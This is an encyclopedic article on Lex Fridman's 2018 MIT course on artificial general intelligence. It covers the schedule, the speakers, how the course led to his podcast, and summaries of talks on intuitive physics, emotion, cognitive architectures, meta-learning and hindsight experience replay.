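# MIT 6.S099 Artificial General Intelligence: Lex Fridman's 2018 lecture course

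## What was the course, and what came of it?

6.S099, Artificial General Intelligence, was a short course that Lex Fridman, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran there in January and February 2018. Fridman gave the opening lecture, followed by guests from cognitive science, psychology, robotics, computing, arms policy and AI companies. Most of them discussed, from the perspective of their own fields, how people might build a machine with human-level intelligence. The course was open to anyone, and Fridman later posted the talks on YouTube. MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI*, a catalogue of recordings from 2017 to 2020, lists nine from the course. Fridman also recorded the first episodes of what is now the Lex Fridman Podcast as part of the course.

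### The terms, and where AI stood

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, rather than one that does a single task. Nobody had such a machine in 2018. AI's successes were single-task programs, and nearly all the recent ones used neural networks.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set by training. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on data. A loss function measures how wrong the network is as a number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that number, so the loss function defines what counts as an error.

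Ilya Sutskever's *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), one of the course's guest talks, describes training as trying to solve the equations f(xᵢ, θ) = yᵢ for all the examples at once. Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its correct answer, f is the network, and θ stands for all its weights. The computer repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the predictions fit the data. It finds the direction of each change using backpropagation, which passes the error back through the layers from the output to the input.

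Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to earn as much reward as possible. The agent learns by trial and error, without a list of right answers. In Sutskever's account, it adds some randomness to its actions and compares the result with its prediction. If the result is better, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the agent takes those actions more often. Because the environment is also partly random, the goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over many runs.

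The newest famous result in January 2018 was AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had presented a few months before. It learned the board game Go by self-play, competing against copies of itself, without using games by human experts, and it beat the earlier version of AlphaGo. Fridman described this in the opening lecture as the big breakthrough of 2017. He could also point to image classification, where neural networks had overtaken people on ImageNet, the standard test.

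His list of what did not work was longer. Networks still needed large amounts of data labelled by hand, carried little over from one domain to another, and had no efficient way to keep learning once trained. Fridman compared the human brain, which has about 100 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses, with ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network with about 60 million connections. The brain's total is about seven orders of magnitude larger, but he did not suggest that size was the only difference. He said the brain's learning algorithm was mostly unknown.

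Language was a small part of the course. Fridman put off natural language processing to a project and a speaker that he hoped to add in March, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, until June 2018.

### An engineer's course

"Our mission is to engineer intelligence," Fridman told the class on the first evening, and he tied this to MIT's motto, "Mind and Hand". He criticized what he called black-box reasoning, which meant assuming that a human-level machine exists and asking only what it would do to society. He wanted students to look first at what current methods could do and where they failed. One of his slides made the point with a joke from Twitter, which compared a Google intern's loop for trying out neural network settings one after another with the press version of the same event, in which Google's AI had created its own baby AI. He was just as critical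 of engineers who claim to be only scientists and leave the consequences to others.

Fridman believed that the field was "very far away from creating anything resembling human level intelligence", but added that it might not be far away in time, because a single breakthrough could change everything. He compared the search to people feeling around a dark room for a light switch, who cannot say how close the switch is without knowing the size of the room. The course was meant to give students some intuition about the room.

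Fridman also framed the question more technically, drawing an intelligent robot's software as a stack. The software takes in sensor data at the bottom, extracts features, forms representations, reasons with them, and acts at the top. Deep learning had already taken over the lower part, from raw data to classification, and Fridman asked whether a machine could learn the entire stack, as a child does. The stack helps explain several of the invitations. Fridman connected Stephen Wolfram's knowledge-based programming with the reasoning layer, Boston Dynamics' robots with action in the physical world, and Sutskever's work with how much of the stack could be learned.

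According to the official description, which JetsonHacks reprinted in *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* on 31 January 2018, the course would offer insights from deep learning, reinforcement learning, computational neuroscience, robotics, cognitive modeling and psychology, with AI safety and ethics as "additional topics". The description ended with "Listeners are welcome." In the same weeks, Fridman also taught 6.S094, a course on deep learning for self-driving cars that shared some material with 6.S099.

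Listeners only had to turn up. Registered students had work to do, though not a great deal. They had to open an account on the course website, submit five new links to VoteAI, an online collection of articles, papers and videos about AGI, and vote on ten. The votes covered both the quality of a piece and whether its view of AGI was positive or negative. Then they had to enter one of three project competitions:

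- **DreamVision** started from DeepDream, a Google technique that alters a picture to bring out what a neural network detects in it. Students combined it with several streams of video. The course provided the code, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were to pick the most beautiful result.
- **ANGEL** had students train a network to move the muscles of an animated face so that it expressed emotion.
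- **EthicalCar** had them decide how a simulated car should trade speed against harm to pedestrians.

The course asked students to form an opinion and play with a tool, rather than work through the problem sets of a technical course. This fits a two-week series in which a psychologist and an arms-policy campaigner spoke alongside machine-learning researchers.

### The calendar

The earliest version of the programme survives in a Chinese copy from before the first lecture, Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018). Most sessions were scheduled for 7 p.m. in room 54-100, but Ray Kurzweil's and Andrej Karpathy's were scheduled for 1 p.m. in another room. The table combines that schedule with what Fridman announced on the opening night. Most of the upload dates come from Summify's *Lex Fridman*, an index of the YouTube channel, and the date for Moyes comes from Glasp's *MIT AGI* (2018).

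| Speaker | Subject | Date of talk (2018) | Date of upload (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman, MIT | Artificial general intelligence | 22 January | 3 February |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Machines that see, learn and think like people | 23 January | 8 February |
| Ray Kurzweil, Google | Future of intelligence | 24 January | 14 February |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, Northeastern University | How the brain creates emotions | 25 January | 24 February |
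| Nate Derbinsky, Northeastern University | Cognitive architecture | 26 January | 20 March |
| Andrej Karpathy, Tesla | Deep learning | 29 January, as scheduled | No recording in MIT's list |
| Stephen Wolfram, Wolfram Research | Computational universe | 29 January, as announced | 2 March |
| Richard Moyes, Article 36 | Autonomous weapons policy | 30 January, as announced | 17 April |
| Marc Raibert, Boston Dynamics | Robots in the real world | 31 January, as scheduled | Unknown |
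| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Meta-learning and self-play | 1 February | 25 April |

The schedule and Fridman's announcements agree on the dates for the first week. The dates for Wolfram and Moyes are less certain because they come only from Fridman's announcement on 22 January, when he told the class to expect Wolfram on Monday at seven and Moyes "next Tuesday". *Ilya Sutskever*, a set of online notes on Sutskever's talk, separately supports its date.

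The schedule listed three lectures and seven guest talks. MIT's catalogue has nine recordings, one of a lecture and eight of guest talks. The guests are six of the seven on the schedule, plus Wolfram and Moyes. Two scheduled lectures are missing from the catalogue. The Chinese copy of the schedule dates one of them, "Turing Test and Beyond", to Tuesday 20 January, but 20 January was a Saturday. The lecture is listed between the Monday and the Wednesday of the second week, so it must have been planned for 30 January, the evening Fridman gave to Moyes. He also told the class that a project and a speaker on the Turing test and language would come in March, so it looks as if he moved the subject to make room. The other missing lecture, "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence", was to close the course, and Fridman still had that subject on his list on the opening night.

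The official description named safety and ethics as topics, but Moyes was the only guest from arms policy. His organisation, Article 36, works to prevent harm from certain weapons.

No known source establishes whether Karpathy gave his scheduled talk. He was Tesla's director of AI, had come there from OpenAI, and was the only speaker whose subject was listed simply as "Deep Learning". A week before his slot, Fridman still told the class that Karpathy would talk about the limitations and possibilities of the method. MIT's catalogue does not include the talk, but MIT describes the catalogue as a selection. Karpathy's own list of talks has one for 2018, at a conference called Spark-AI, and none at MIT, but he may have left a class visit off the list. Wolfram did not take his place, since Karpathy was due at one o'clock and Wolfram at seven. Karpathy may have cancelled, or he may have spoken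 without a recording that Fridman could release.

JetsonHacks quoted Fridman as planning to release a lecture every other day "until all 20 lectures and guest talks are out". Twenty is too many for either course alone, so he was probably counting both. MIT's catalogue has seventeen for the two together, which leaves three missing. We can't tell from these totals which three they are, or whether they took place.

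The uploads slowed. The opening lecture went up 12 days after Fridman gave it, Tenenbaum's talk after 16 days and Kurzweil's after three weeks, but Moyes's took 77 days and Sutskever's 83. Most people who followed the course on YouTube therefore saw it as a series running from February into spring, in a different order from the students. According to the notes on the video of Raibert's talk, *Boston Dynamics*, the team had no direct capture of the slides and had to use low-resolution footage of the screen. Raibert and Fridman had also asked the audience not to release some robot videos before the company did.

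### What followed in 2018 and 2019

Fridman called the January sessions the course's "first iteration". He said he had already booked several more speakers, and he hoped to continue throughout 2018 with AI ethics and bias, creativity, neuroscience and language. He admitted that a course on human-level intelligence had, "shockingly", no computational neuroscientist in its first two weeks. He also promised conversations on video.

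The conversations are the part of the plan that had a clear lasting result. On 19 April 2018, six days before he posted Sutskever's lecture, Fridman published an interview with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. The interview is now episode 1 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman opened with "As part of MIT course 6S099" and sent viewers to the course website for other "lectures or conversations like this one". Local radio stations had interfered with the recording, and Fridman told viewers he had been learning audio repair software to remove them. The two talked about life elsewhere in the universe, consciousness, and whether an AGI would want to preserve itself.

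The second episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Christof Koch*, began in the same way on 29 May. Koch was the chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, so the course did get a neuroscientist, four months late. The audio feed came afterwards; the episode list in *Lex Fridman Podcast* dates the Tegmark interview to 26 August 2018. By the seventeenth episode, with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Fridman had dropped the course number and introduced the conversation as part of the Artificial Intelligence Podcast "at MIT and beyond". His range of guests had already begun to widen by November 2018, when he interviewed Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, and Jeff Atwood, a founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow.

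Fridman traces the podcast further back, to the fourth evening of the course, when Barrett asked to have a conversation with him in front of the class instead of giving a lecture. When she came on the podcast in 2020, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Lisa Feldman Barrett*, he recalled that evening as "scary and gratifying" and as "one of the early moments that led me to start this very podcast". He was speaking more than two years later and called it only one of the moments, so it would be too much to call that evening the origin, but the dates fit his account. Fridman also reissued the classroom conversation as an audio episode, and its description, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Lisa Feldman Barrett*, places it in the MIT course.

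The rest of the plan is harder to find. MIT's catalogue for 2018 has no talk on bias and none on natural language processing. Nor does it have anything under the AGI title in later years. In 2019 Fridman lectured on the basics of deep learning, on the state of the art, on deep reinforcement learning and on self-driving cars, and the guests were from the driverless-car companies Waymo, Voyage and Aptiv. In an introduction that matches the first of those lectures, Fridman presented it as part of "a series of courses on deep learning". The catalogue for 2020 has four talks:

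- Fridman on the state of deep learning
- Andrew Trask on privacy
- Vivienne Sze on efficient computing
- Vladimir Vapnik on the statistical theory of learning

The 2019 lectures continued the course only loosely. Fridman was still teaching AI at MIT and posting the lectures, but they covered deep learning and its uses, and the catalogue doesn't list a second run of 6.S099. The broad discussions of human-level intelligence with guests from many fields had moved to the podcast.

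### Who watched

A site that collects YouTube statistics has view counts for four of the nine recordings. The counts are undated, but all four come from a time when the channel had 4.82 million subscribers, so they can be compared with each other.

| Recording | Views |
|---|---|
| Wolfram's *Computational Universe* | 142,807 |
| MIT's opening lecture | 139,650 |
| Raibert | 93,704 |
| Moyes's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy* | 13,218 |

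Wolfram's view count is the highest of these four and almost eleven times Moyes's. The figures leave out Kurzweil, Sutskever, Tenenbaum, Barrett and Derbinsky, so Wolfram's talk may well not be the most watched of the course. Glasp lists a slightly higher count for Moyes, 13,700, also undated.

The view counts don't show that people who came for AGI did not care about weapons policy. Wolfram was famous long before 2018 and Boston Dynamics' robots were already popular on video, while few people outside disarmament circles would have known Moyes's name. A view also counts the same whether someone watched two minutes or all 115 of Wolfram's lecture, and it doesn't show whether the viewer learned anything. The totals also include years of later views, during which the channel grew enormously, so they are no guide to the audience of 2018.

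Sutskever's talk illustrates that last problem well. In the comments under a copy of the video (Sutskever 2018, *Ilya Sutskever*), one viewer, looking back in 2023 after GPT-4, writes that the predictions were accurate. Another sympathises with him over "the OpenAI saga", and a third, in December 2023, is amused to hear him mention Q-learning, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These people watched the lecture because of what had since happened to Sutskever and OpenAI.

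The course left few documented traces outside YouTube. An October 2018 blog post, *MIT AGI* (2018), recommended Sutskever's talk and repeated a question from its discussion period, whether human brains do anything like backpropagation, in the hope that a neuroscientist would address it. The clearest case of reuse for teaching is at MIT itself, where the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines hosts Tenenbaum (2018), in *MIT AGI*, with a searchable transcript and a reading list of five papers, including studies of how infants reason about objects and other people's goals.

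## What did the lecturers who started from the human mind propose?

Josh Tenenbaum, Ray Kurzweil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Nate Derbinsky spoke on the four days after Fridman's opening lecture. All four looked to people for clues to general intelligence, but they disagreed about what engineers should copy. Tenenbaum, who leads a computational cognitive science group at MIT, wanted to copy children's models of the world. Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, wanted to copy the layered organisation of the neocortex, the brain's thin outer sheet. Barrett, a psychologist, started from the body, which the brain has to keep alive. Derbinsky, a computer scientist, wanted to use one fixed set of memories and decision procedures for every task.

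### Recognising patterns and modelling the world

Tenenbaum said in *Building machines that see, learn, and think like people* that the field had "AI technologies" but no real AI. Each was a system that a large team had built to do one thing. AlphaGo could beat the world's best Go player, but it couldn't tell anyone that Go is a game.

Tenenbaum thought deep learning had come close to solving pattern recognition, the task of finding regularities in data that predict a label or some other signal. Modelling the world involves more, because a person with a model can explain what they see, imagine something they have never seen, plan how to create it, and build a new model when the old one fails.

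Tenenbaum's test case was image captioning. The captioning systems joined a network that recognised images to one that produced sentences, and they had beaten human accuracy on test pictures from their own data set. Tenenbaum looked at how one of them, Microsoft's CaptionBot, handled random pictures from the web, which a Twitter bot fed to it. CaptionBot correctly described a person playing football. It also described a group of people on top of a mountain where there was nobody, an error Tenenbaum attributed to how often people appear in the training pictures. He then tried it on a holiday photograph of a tic-tac-toe game laid out with ropes on the grass. A child standing there could see the winning move, but CaptionBot described the picture as a close-up of a sign.

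Tenenbaum argued that a system that makes these mistakes probably doesn't understand the pictures it gets right either. He was demonstrating the problem rather than measuring it, and he admitted that he had picked some of the images because they were funny and that Microsoft had since improved the system.

Tenenbaum also borrowed a harder picture from a blog post by Andrej Karpathy, in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, you need to know that a scale responds to force, that the man being weighed can't see the foot, and that the people smiling behind him can. CaptionBot described the picture as a group of people next to a man in a suit and tie. Karpathy told Tenenbaum by email that he didn't think the field had made much progress since he wrote the post about five years earlier. The photograph is a poor test now, because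 Karpathy's explanation has been online for years and may well be in the training data of a model trained on the web.

### Will this stack of blocks fall?

Tenenbaum called his alternative the "game engine in the head". Video games use physics engines, programs that quickly approximate how objects will fall and collide. He proposed that evolution has given people something similar, inside a framework for reasoning about uncertainty.

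Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, turned this into a model that can answer a simple question: will this tower of ten blocks fall? The model works as follows:

1. It takes the position of each block and shifts it by a small random amount, because people don't see exactly where the blocks are. The typical shift is 20% of the length of a block's shorter side.
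2. It adds a small random push, about as strong as a light tap.
3. It runs a physics engine forward in short steps, with gravity, friction and collisions, and records the share of blocks that fall.
4. It repeats this with new random shifts and pushes, and averages the results.

With K runs, the answer is (1/K) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K), where sᵢ is the share of blocks that fell in run i. If 8, 0 and 10 blocks of a ten-block tower fall in three runs, the shares are 0.8, 0 and 1. The answer is then 0.6, which means the tower is fairly unstable.

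In the first experiment, 13 people rated each of 60 towers six times on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's was 0.92. When the researchers took out the randomness and ran the exact physics, the correlation dropped to 0.64. One delicately balanced tower shows why. It stands up under exact physics, but nearly any small shift brings it down, and people rated it among the least stable.

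The researchers chose the sizes of the shift and the push to fit people's ratings, which inflates the 0.92. But they kept the same values when they asked which way the tower would fall, and the model still did well. In later experiments, they made some blocks ten times heavier than others, or asked whether a bump to a table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. Tenenbaum tried the red and yellow task on the class.

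| Question | Correlation with the full model | Correlation with a reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (exact physics) |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 (exact physics) |
| Will it fall, with light and heavy blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| In which direction, with light and heavy blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Red or yellow, bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles on the table) |
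| Red or yellow, bump from a known side? | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles on the table) |

Battaglia and colleagues estimated, from how much people's answers varied, that each judgment used only about three to seven simulations. Practice and feedback made no difference, and ten new people who got no feedback gave nearly the same ratings. That suggests people had the ability before the experiment.

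It is harder to show that people do this by simulation. The researchers tested a rival account, in which people judge from visible features such as the tower's height, and it fitted people's judgments less well. But by 2016 AI researchers had trained a neural network to judge block towers directly from images, and it did as well as people on pictures of real blocks. So pattern recognition can do this particular task, at least after training on it.

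Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) make the broadest criticism in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*. They think simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics. They argue that people make different mistakes about the same situation depending on the task. People do very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's bob after someone cuts the string, but much better when asked to place a bucket to catch it. A single mental physics engine should give the same answer both times. People can also reach an answer without simulating. When a bouncing ball has to reach one target before the other whatever path it takes, they see this sooner than they could by simulating it. Davis and colleagues add that researchers have favoured blocks and balls, which physics engines handle well, over things like cutting food with a knife.

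Other work leaves the mechanism open. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a special capacity for physics and that noisy simulation matches their predictions on many tasks, but that general rules could produce the same predictions. Tenenbaum and several colleagues, including Smith and Hamrick, have kept to the original idea in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, which again describes people as considering a range of possible futures.

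### Why copy a child?

Tenenbaum applied the same approach to other people's goals. In one demonstration, a woman reached for one of 16 objects. For each object, the model planned the reach that would take the least energy, then compared these plans with her actual movement using Bayes' rule: P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal). The model identified the right object well before she touched it, at about the time most of the class had raised their hands.

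He said that reverse-engineering the mind had a higher expected value than scaling up industry's tools, though he never said that scaling couldn't work. His reason was that companies look for returns within about two years and weren't really trying to build common sense. There was also precedent for his approach, since psychologists and cognitive scientists had published much of the early mathematics of neural networks and reinforcement learning, often in psychology journals. And children need far less data than machines. Google was collecting hundreds of thousands of attempts to teach robot arms to pick things up, while a toddler can work out how to put one stack of cups on top of another. Nine days later, Ilya Sutskever took the opposite view, expecting human-level systems to arrive before anyone understands the brain.

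The biggest gap in Tenenbaum's case was learning. He admitted that the physics and goal models didn't learn, since his group had written the programs by hand. If knowledge takes the form of programs, a child has to learn by writing them, and nobody knew how to search the space of possible programs efficiently with nothing like backpropagation to guide the search. His group's best example was a system that saw one unfamiliar handwritten character, inferred the strokes behind it and drew new versions. Judges couldn't tell these from people's drawings, but handwritten characters are a very narrow domain.

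His description of AI as a collection of single-task machines no longer holds. General-purpose models now write programs, describe photographs and answer questions on almost any subject, and their makers built them mostly by scaling up neural networks. That counts against his bet on the best route, but it doesn't settle whether people simulate physics.

### A hierarchy of small patterns

Kurzweil, in *Future of Intelligence*, proposed a much simpler design. He described the neocortex as about 300 million copies of one module, each with about 100 neurons, or 30 billion in all. Each module learns a simple sequence and passes its output to other modules, which learn sequences of those sequences. In reading, for example, low modules might respond to strokes, higher ones to letters, and still higher ones to words.

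As evidence, Kurzweil noted that people can recite the alphabet forwards but not backwards, unless they learn the reverse as a new sequence. The rest of his evidence came from anatomy. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had found the same repeating pattern all over the neocortex, and people who lose the region that recognises faces can learn to recognise them again with another region. Kurzweil also cited a European project that had identified a repeating module of about 100 neurons.

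Kurzweil acknowledged that many neuroscientists still believed that brain regions with different jobs must work on different principles. He also conceded that nobody fully understood how the neocortex creates its hierarchy. He was more confident about what happens inside a module, which he said was basically a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence that passes through unseen states, each with some probability of leading to the next. He had used such models for speech recognition in the 1980s. In the talk, he proposed no experiment that would distinguish this account of the brain from its rivals.

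At Google, Kurzweil led a team of about 45 people who applied the idea to language. One result was Smart Reply, which reads an email in Gmail and suggests three short answers. The team represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that a network learns, and then made another embedding for each sentence. Kurzweil called the suggestions "quite on point" but gave no figures. Smart Reply is also weak evidence about how the brain works, because his team had replaced the Markov models with networks trained by backpropagation, which he had just told the class the brain doesn't use.

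Kurzweil complained that in deep learning "life begins at a billion examples", while a person can learn from being told something once or twice. He saw one way round this, which was to generate the data. A program can do so through self-play when the rules fit on a page, as in Go. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about three and a half million miles on real roads, which was enough to build a simulator in which they drove a billion more. Language seemed harder because the plentiful text was unlabelled, and any labels would be more language that the machine couldn't understand.

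Kurzweil was right that the models would need enormous amounts of data, but people didn't have to label most of it. A language model learns to predict the next word, and the text already contains the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-1 used this method five months after the talk.

### A brain with a body to run

Kurzweil told the class that the neocortex was the part of the brain to study. The next day, in *How the Brain Creates Emotions*, Barrett began instead with the claim that brains evolved to control bodies, and that thinking, feeling and seeing serve that purpose. In this process, called allostasis, the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it. For instance, your brain has to raise your blood pressure before you stand up, or you'll fall.

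In Barrett's account, this regulation produces simple feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up, which she called affect. The brain makes emotions from these feelings by using past experience to guess what they mean. An ache in the stomach can become hunger, disgust or longing, depending on the situation. Children learn these categories from the people around them, largely through words. Barrett described experiments in which an adult gives several different-looking objects the same made-up name. If the first one beeps, a three-month-old expects the others to beep too.

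Anger has no single form to detect. Heart rate can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. Barrett thought technology companies were spending large sums on emotion detectors that actually detect facial movements. She compared emotions to money, which is real because people agree on what it means.

Barrett acknowledged that scientists disagree about this. The older view is that everyone is born with circuits for anger, fear and other emotions, each with its own typical expression and bodily response. She said there was no strong evidence for universal expressions, but she didn't go through the studies on either side in the hour-long conversation.

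She concluded that a human-like artificial agent needs "something like a body", meaning several systems it has to keep in balance. She called this necessary but not sufficient. The requirement is rather loose, and software might easily meet a weak version of it. When a student asked whether Amazon's Alexa might qualify if it had some kind of allostatic target, she said "Sure". She also said a brain that once had a body can go on simulating it.

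Barrett doubted that a system without anything like a body could even seem very human. Many people now find chatbots convincingly human in conversation, which counts against that part of her claim. It doesn't refute her view of feelings, since a machine can write well about sadness without feeling any.

### ANGEL

The course ran its own experiment in artificial emotion, a competition called ANGEL (Artificial Neural Generator of Emotion and Language). According to MIT's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening lecture, students used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one moment to the next, to control a face with 26 muscles for ten seconds. Viewers on Mechanical Turk chose the face they preferred from each pair, and the most loved face would win. Fridman and his teaching assistants also planned to enter, with their own expressions mapped onto the same kind of face,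 as a wordless version of the Turing test.

Fridman thought Barrett's theory supported the project. He reasoned that if people learn how to express emotion from their society, a machine can learn it too. That much follows, because viewers vote for the expressions they have learned to read, and these are the kind of shared convention Barrett described.

But her theory also limits what a win would mean. She said that people interpret a face along with the voice, posture and situation, and ANGEL removed nearly all of that. The face also had no body to regulate, so on her account it had nothing to make an emotion from. When Fridman asked her how to build a robot people could fall in love with, she replied that people already fall in love with their cars, and that the question was whether the robot would love them back. ANGEL could measure how viewers felt about a face, but not whether the face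 itself felt anything. No results from the competition are known.

### One design for every task

In *Cognitive Architecture*, Derbinsky began with a problem in psychology. Researchers had good laws for separate abilities, such as how long it takes to point at a target or how fast people improve with practice, but nobody could combine them to predict how a person plays chess. In 1987 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed building the whole system instead. A cognitive architecture is a design for memory, perception and decision that stays the same from task to task, while the knowledge in it changes.

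Derbinsky discussed four cognitive architectures. Spaun simulates about two and a half million neurons, and can look at a handwritten digit and draw it with a simulated arm. ACT-R predicts how long people take, what errors they make, and which brain areas will be active. Sigma implements many of the same functions using one kind of mathematical graph. Soar, which Derbinsky had worked on, is meant more for building capable agents than for imitating people. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) reports that the similarities between Soar, ACT-R and Sigma led to a shared outline, the Common Model of Cognition.

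Soar runs in a loop. Rosie, a Soar system with a camera and a robot arm, makes a good example. Suppose that someone tells it to move a green block to the garbage:

1. The camera software and the typed command put new information into working memory, which holds what the agent currently knows about the situation.
2. All the if-then rules that match this information fire at once. Some propose actions, such as picking up the block, and others say which actions are better.
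3. A simple, fixed procedure compares these preferences and selects one action.
4. More rules carry it out. They may look up facts or past experiences in long-term memory, or send a command to the arm. Then the loop starts again.

Each loop must take less than 50 milliseconds, roughly the shortest delay people notice, and most take less than one millisecond. Complicated behaviour comes from many quick decisions in a row. If Soar has to solve a smaller problem first, it can save the result as a new rule and skip the work next time.

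At the start, Rosie had no meanings for "blue", "green" or "move". An instructor explained the colours and talked it through moving a blue rectangle to the table. Rosie could then move a green object to the garbage with no further help.

Derbinsky's best evidence that copying people can improve an AI system was his group's work on forgetting. ACT-R scores each memory by how recently and how often the agent has used it, with the standard formula B = ln(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ), where tⱼ is the time since each use and d sets the rate of decay. With d = 0.5, a memory used one minute and four minutes ago scores ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41, while one used only a minute ago scores 0. Derbinsky's group let Soar drop low-scoring items that it could probably reconstruct. Forgetting kept a robot mapping a university building under the 50-millisecond limit, which it had previously exceeded within an hour. In a dice game,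 forgetting cut the memory Soar needed after 40,000 games from two gigabytes to less than one, and Soar played just as well.

Derbinsky acknowledged that big practical successes were rare and that much of the research still involved moving blocks around a table. Adding an ability to Soar took a lot of software engineering, whereas deep learning could often improve with more data and computing power. It was also unclear how to get from raw pixels to the stable symbols that the rules need. He said he would use a neural network to find objects in a picture, and he didn't see the two approaches as rivals.

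He opened by saying he wished he could ask Alexa for a script to synchronise his class files and, if it couldn't write one, have it ask him to teach it. Today's language models can write that script straight away because they learned how from their training data. Like Soar, the agents that companies build on these models run in a loop of reading input, choosing an action and checking the result, but a trained network now handles most of what Soar's designers assigned to hand-written rules.

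## What did the lecturers who started from computation and learning propose?

Ilya Sutskever, Stephen Wolfram and Marc Raibert relied much less on psychology. Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director of OpenAI, wanted to train neural networks on ever harder tasks. Wolfram, who created the mathematics software Mathematica, wanted to give computers the knowledge people already have and have them calculate answers from it. Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, built robots that could keep their balance outside the laboratory.

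### Searching for a circuit

Sutskever began *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* by asking why deep learning works. He started from a theorem about short programs: of all the programs that fit a set of data well, the shortest will also predict new data as well as any method can. For example, if the data are a million digits alternating between 0 and 1, a one-line program can print them and predict the next one. A program that stores all the digits fits the data just as well but can't predict anything. If no program is shorter than the data, the data are random and there is no pattern to find.

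Sutskever said that finding the shortest program was impossible with today's tools. Changing one line inside a loop can change everything the program does, so there is no gradual path from a bad program to a good one. In fact, mathematicians have proved that no general method for finding the shortest program can exist.

Tenenbaum had met a similar obstacle when he proposed that children learn by writing programs. Sutskever responded by settling for small circuits, meaning neural networks. A small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only a little, so backpropagation can find which changes would help. Sutskever called this "the miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands".

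The circuit is worth finding because it can do a lot. A network with 50 layers is like a parallel computer that runs for 50 steps, and Sutskever said a network with just two hidden layers can learn to sort a list of numbers.

He first told the class that backpropagation finds the best small circuit, but he qualified this during questions. For some specially designed data sets, finding the best weights is NP-complete even for a tiny network, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Engineers "just try gradient descent anyway", he said, and somehow it works. Training also doesn't change the size of the network, which the engineer chooses beforehand. So the theorem about short programs explains why a compact solution would be good, but it doesn't prove that training will find one.

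### Learning to learn

Reinforcement learning, in Sutskever's one-sentence version, means trying something new and doing more of it if it beats your expectation. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, give the usual formula for the change to the weights:

g = E[A × ∇ log π(action | state)]

Here π is the probability that the agent takes the action, ∇ log π is the change to the weights that would make that action more likely, A is how much better the result was than expected, and E is the average over many tries. If the agent expected three points and got five, A is 2 and the action becomes more likely, but if it got only one, A is −2 and the action becomes less likely.

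This method needs a huge number of tries. Meta-learning is meant to make learning faster by training a system on many tasks. A single case in ordinary training might be a picture and its label, but in meta-learning it is a whole small task, such as ten labelled pictures and an eleventh that the network has to label. After enough of these tasks, the network has learned how to use the ten examples to label the eleventh picture.

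Sutskever called meta-learning "a beautiful idea that doesn't really work, but it kind of works". One success was recognising handwritten characters. According to *Meta Learning and Self Play*, a set of notes on the talk, a system shown one example each of 20 unfamiliar characters could identify new examples of them with 98% accuracy.

In another success, a robot arm pushed a hockey puck to a target. An arm trained in one simulator struggled in the real world, because no simulator gets friction and contact exactly right. So the researchers randomly varied the friction, masses and sizes of objects, without giving the network the values. The network had to infer them from the results of its pushes. It then did much better on the real robot, although Sutskever showed this with videos and gave no success rates.

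The main limitation was that new tasks had to resemble the training tasks. Sutskever compared this to leaving school for a job, where only some of what you learned is useful. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 partly overcame this limitation without anyone designing a set of training tasks. It was trained only to predict the next word, but it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

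### Aiming for A and reaching B

An agent that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from. Engineers often solve this by giving it small rewards for getting closer to the goal, but these are hard to design. Hindsight experience replay avoids the problem by changing the goal after the attempt.

Suppose the agent aims for state A but reaches state B. The attempt is still an example of how to reach B, so the algorithm stores it twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as a success at reaching B. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare such an attempt to a hockey shot that misses on the right but would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

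They tested the idea on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and gets −1 for every step until the row matches a target. Say the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1011, but the agent flips the first two bits and ends at 1100. Both flips get −1 under the original target. If the algorithm replaces the target with 1100, the second flip counts as a success. The network receives the target as part of its input, so learning to reach 1100 can also help it reach other targets.

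Without this trick, the agent could handle at most 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With it, the agent easily handled up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion. A simulated robot arm rewarded only for success also learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box, and the skills carried over to a real arm.

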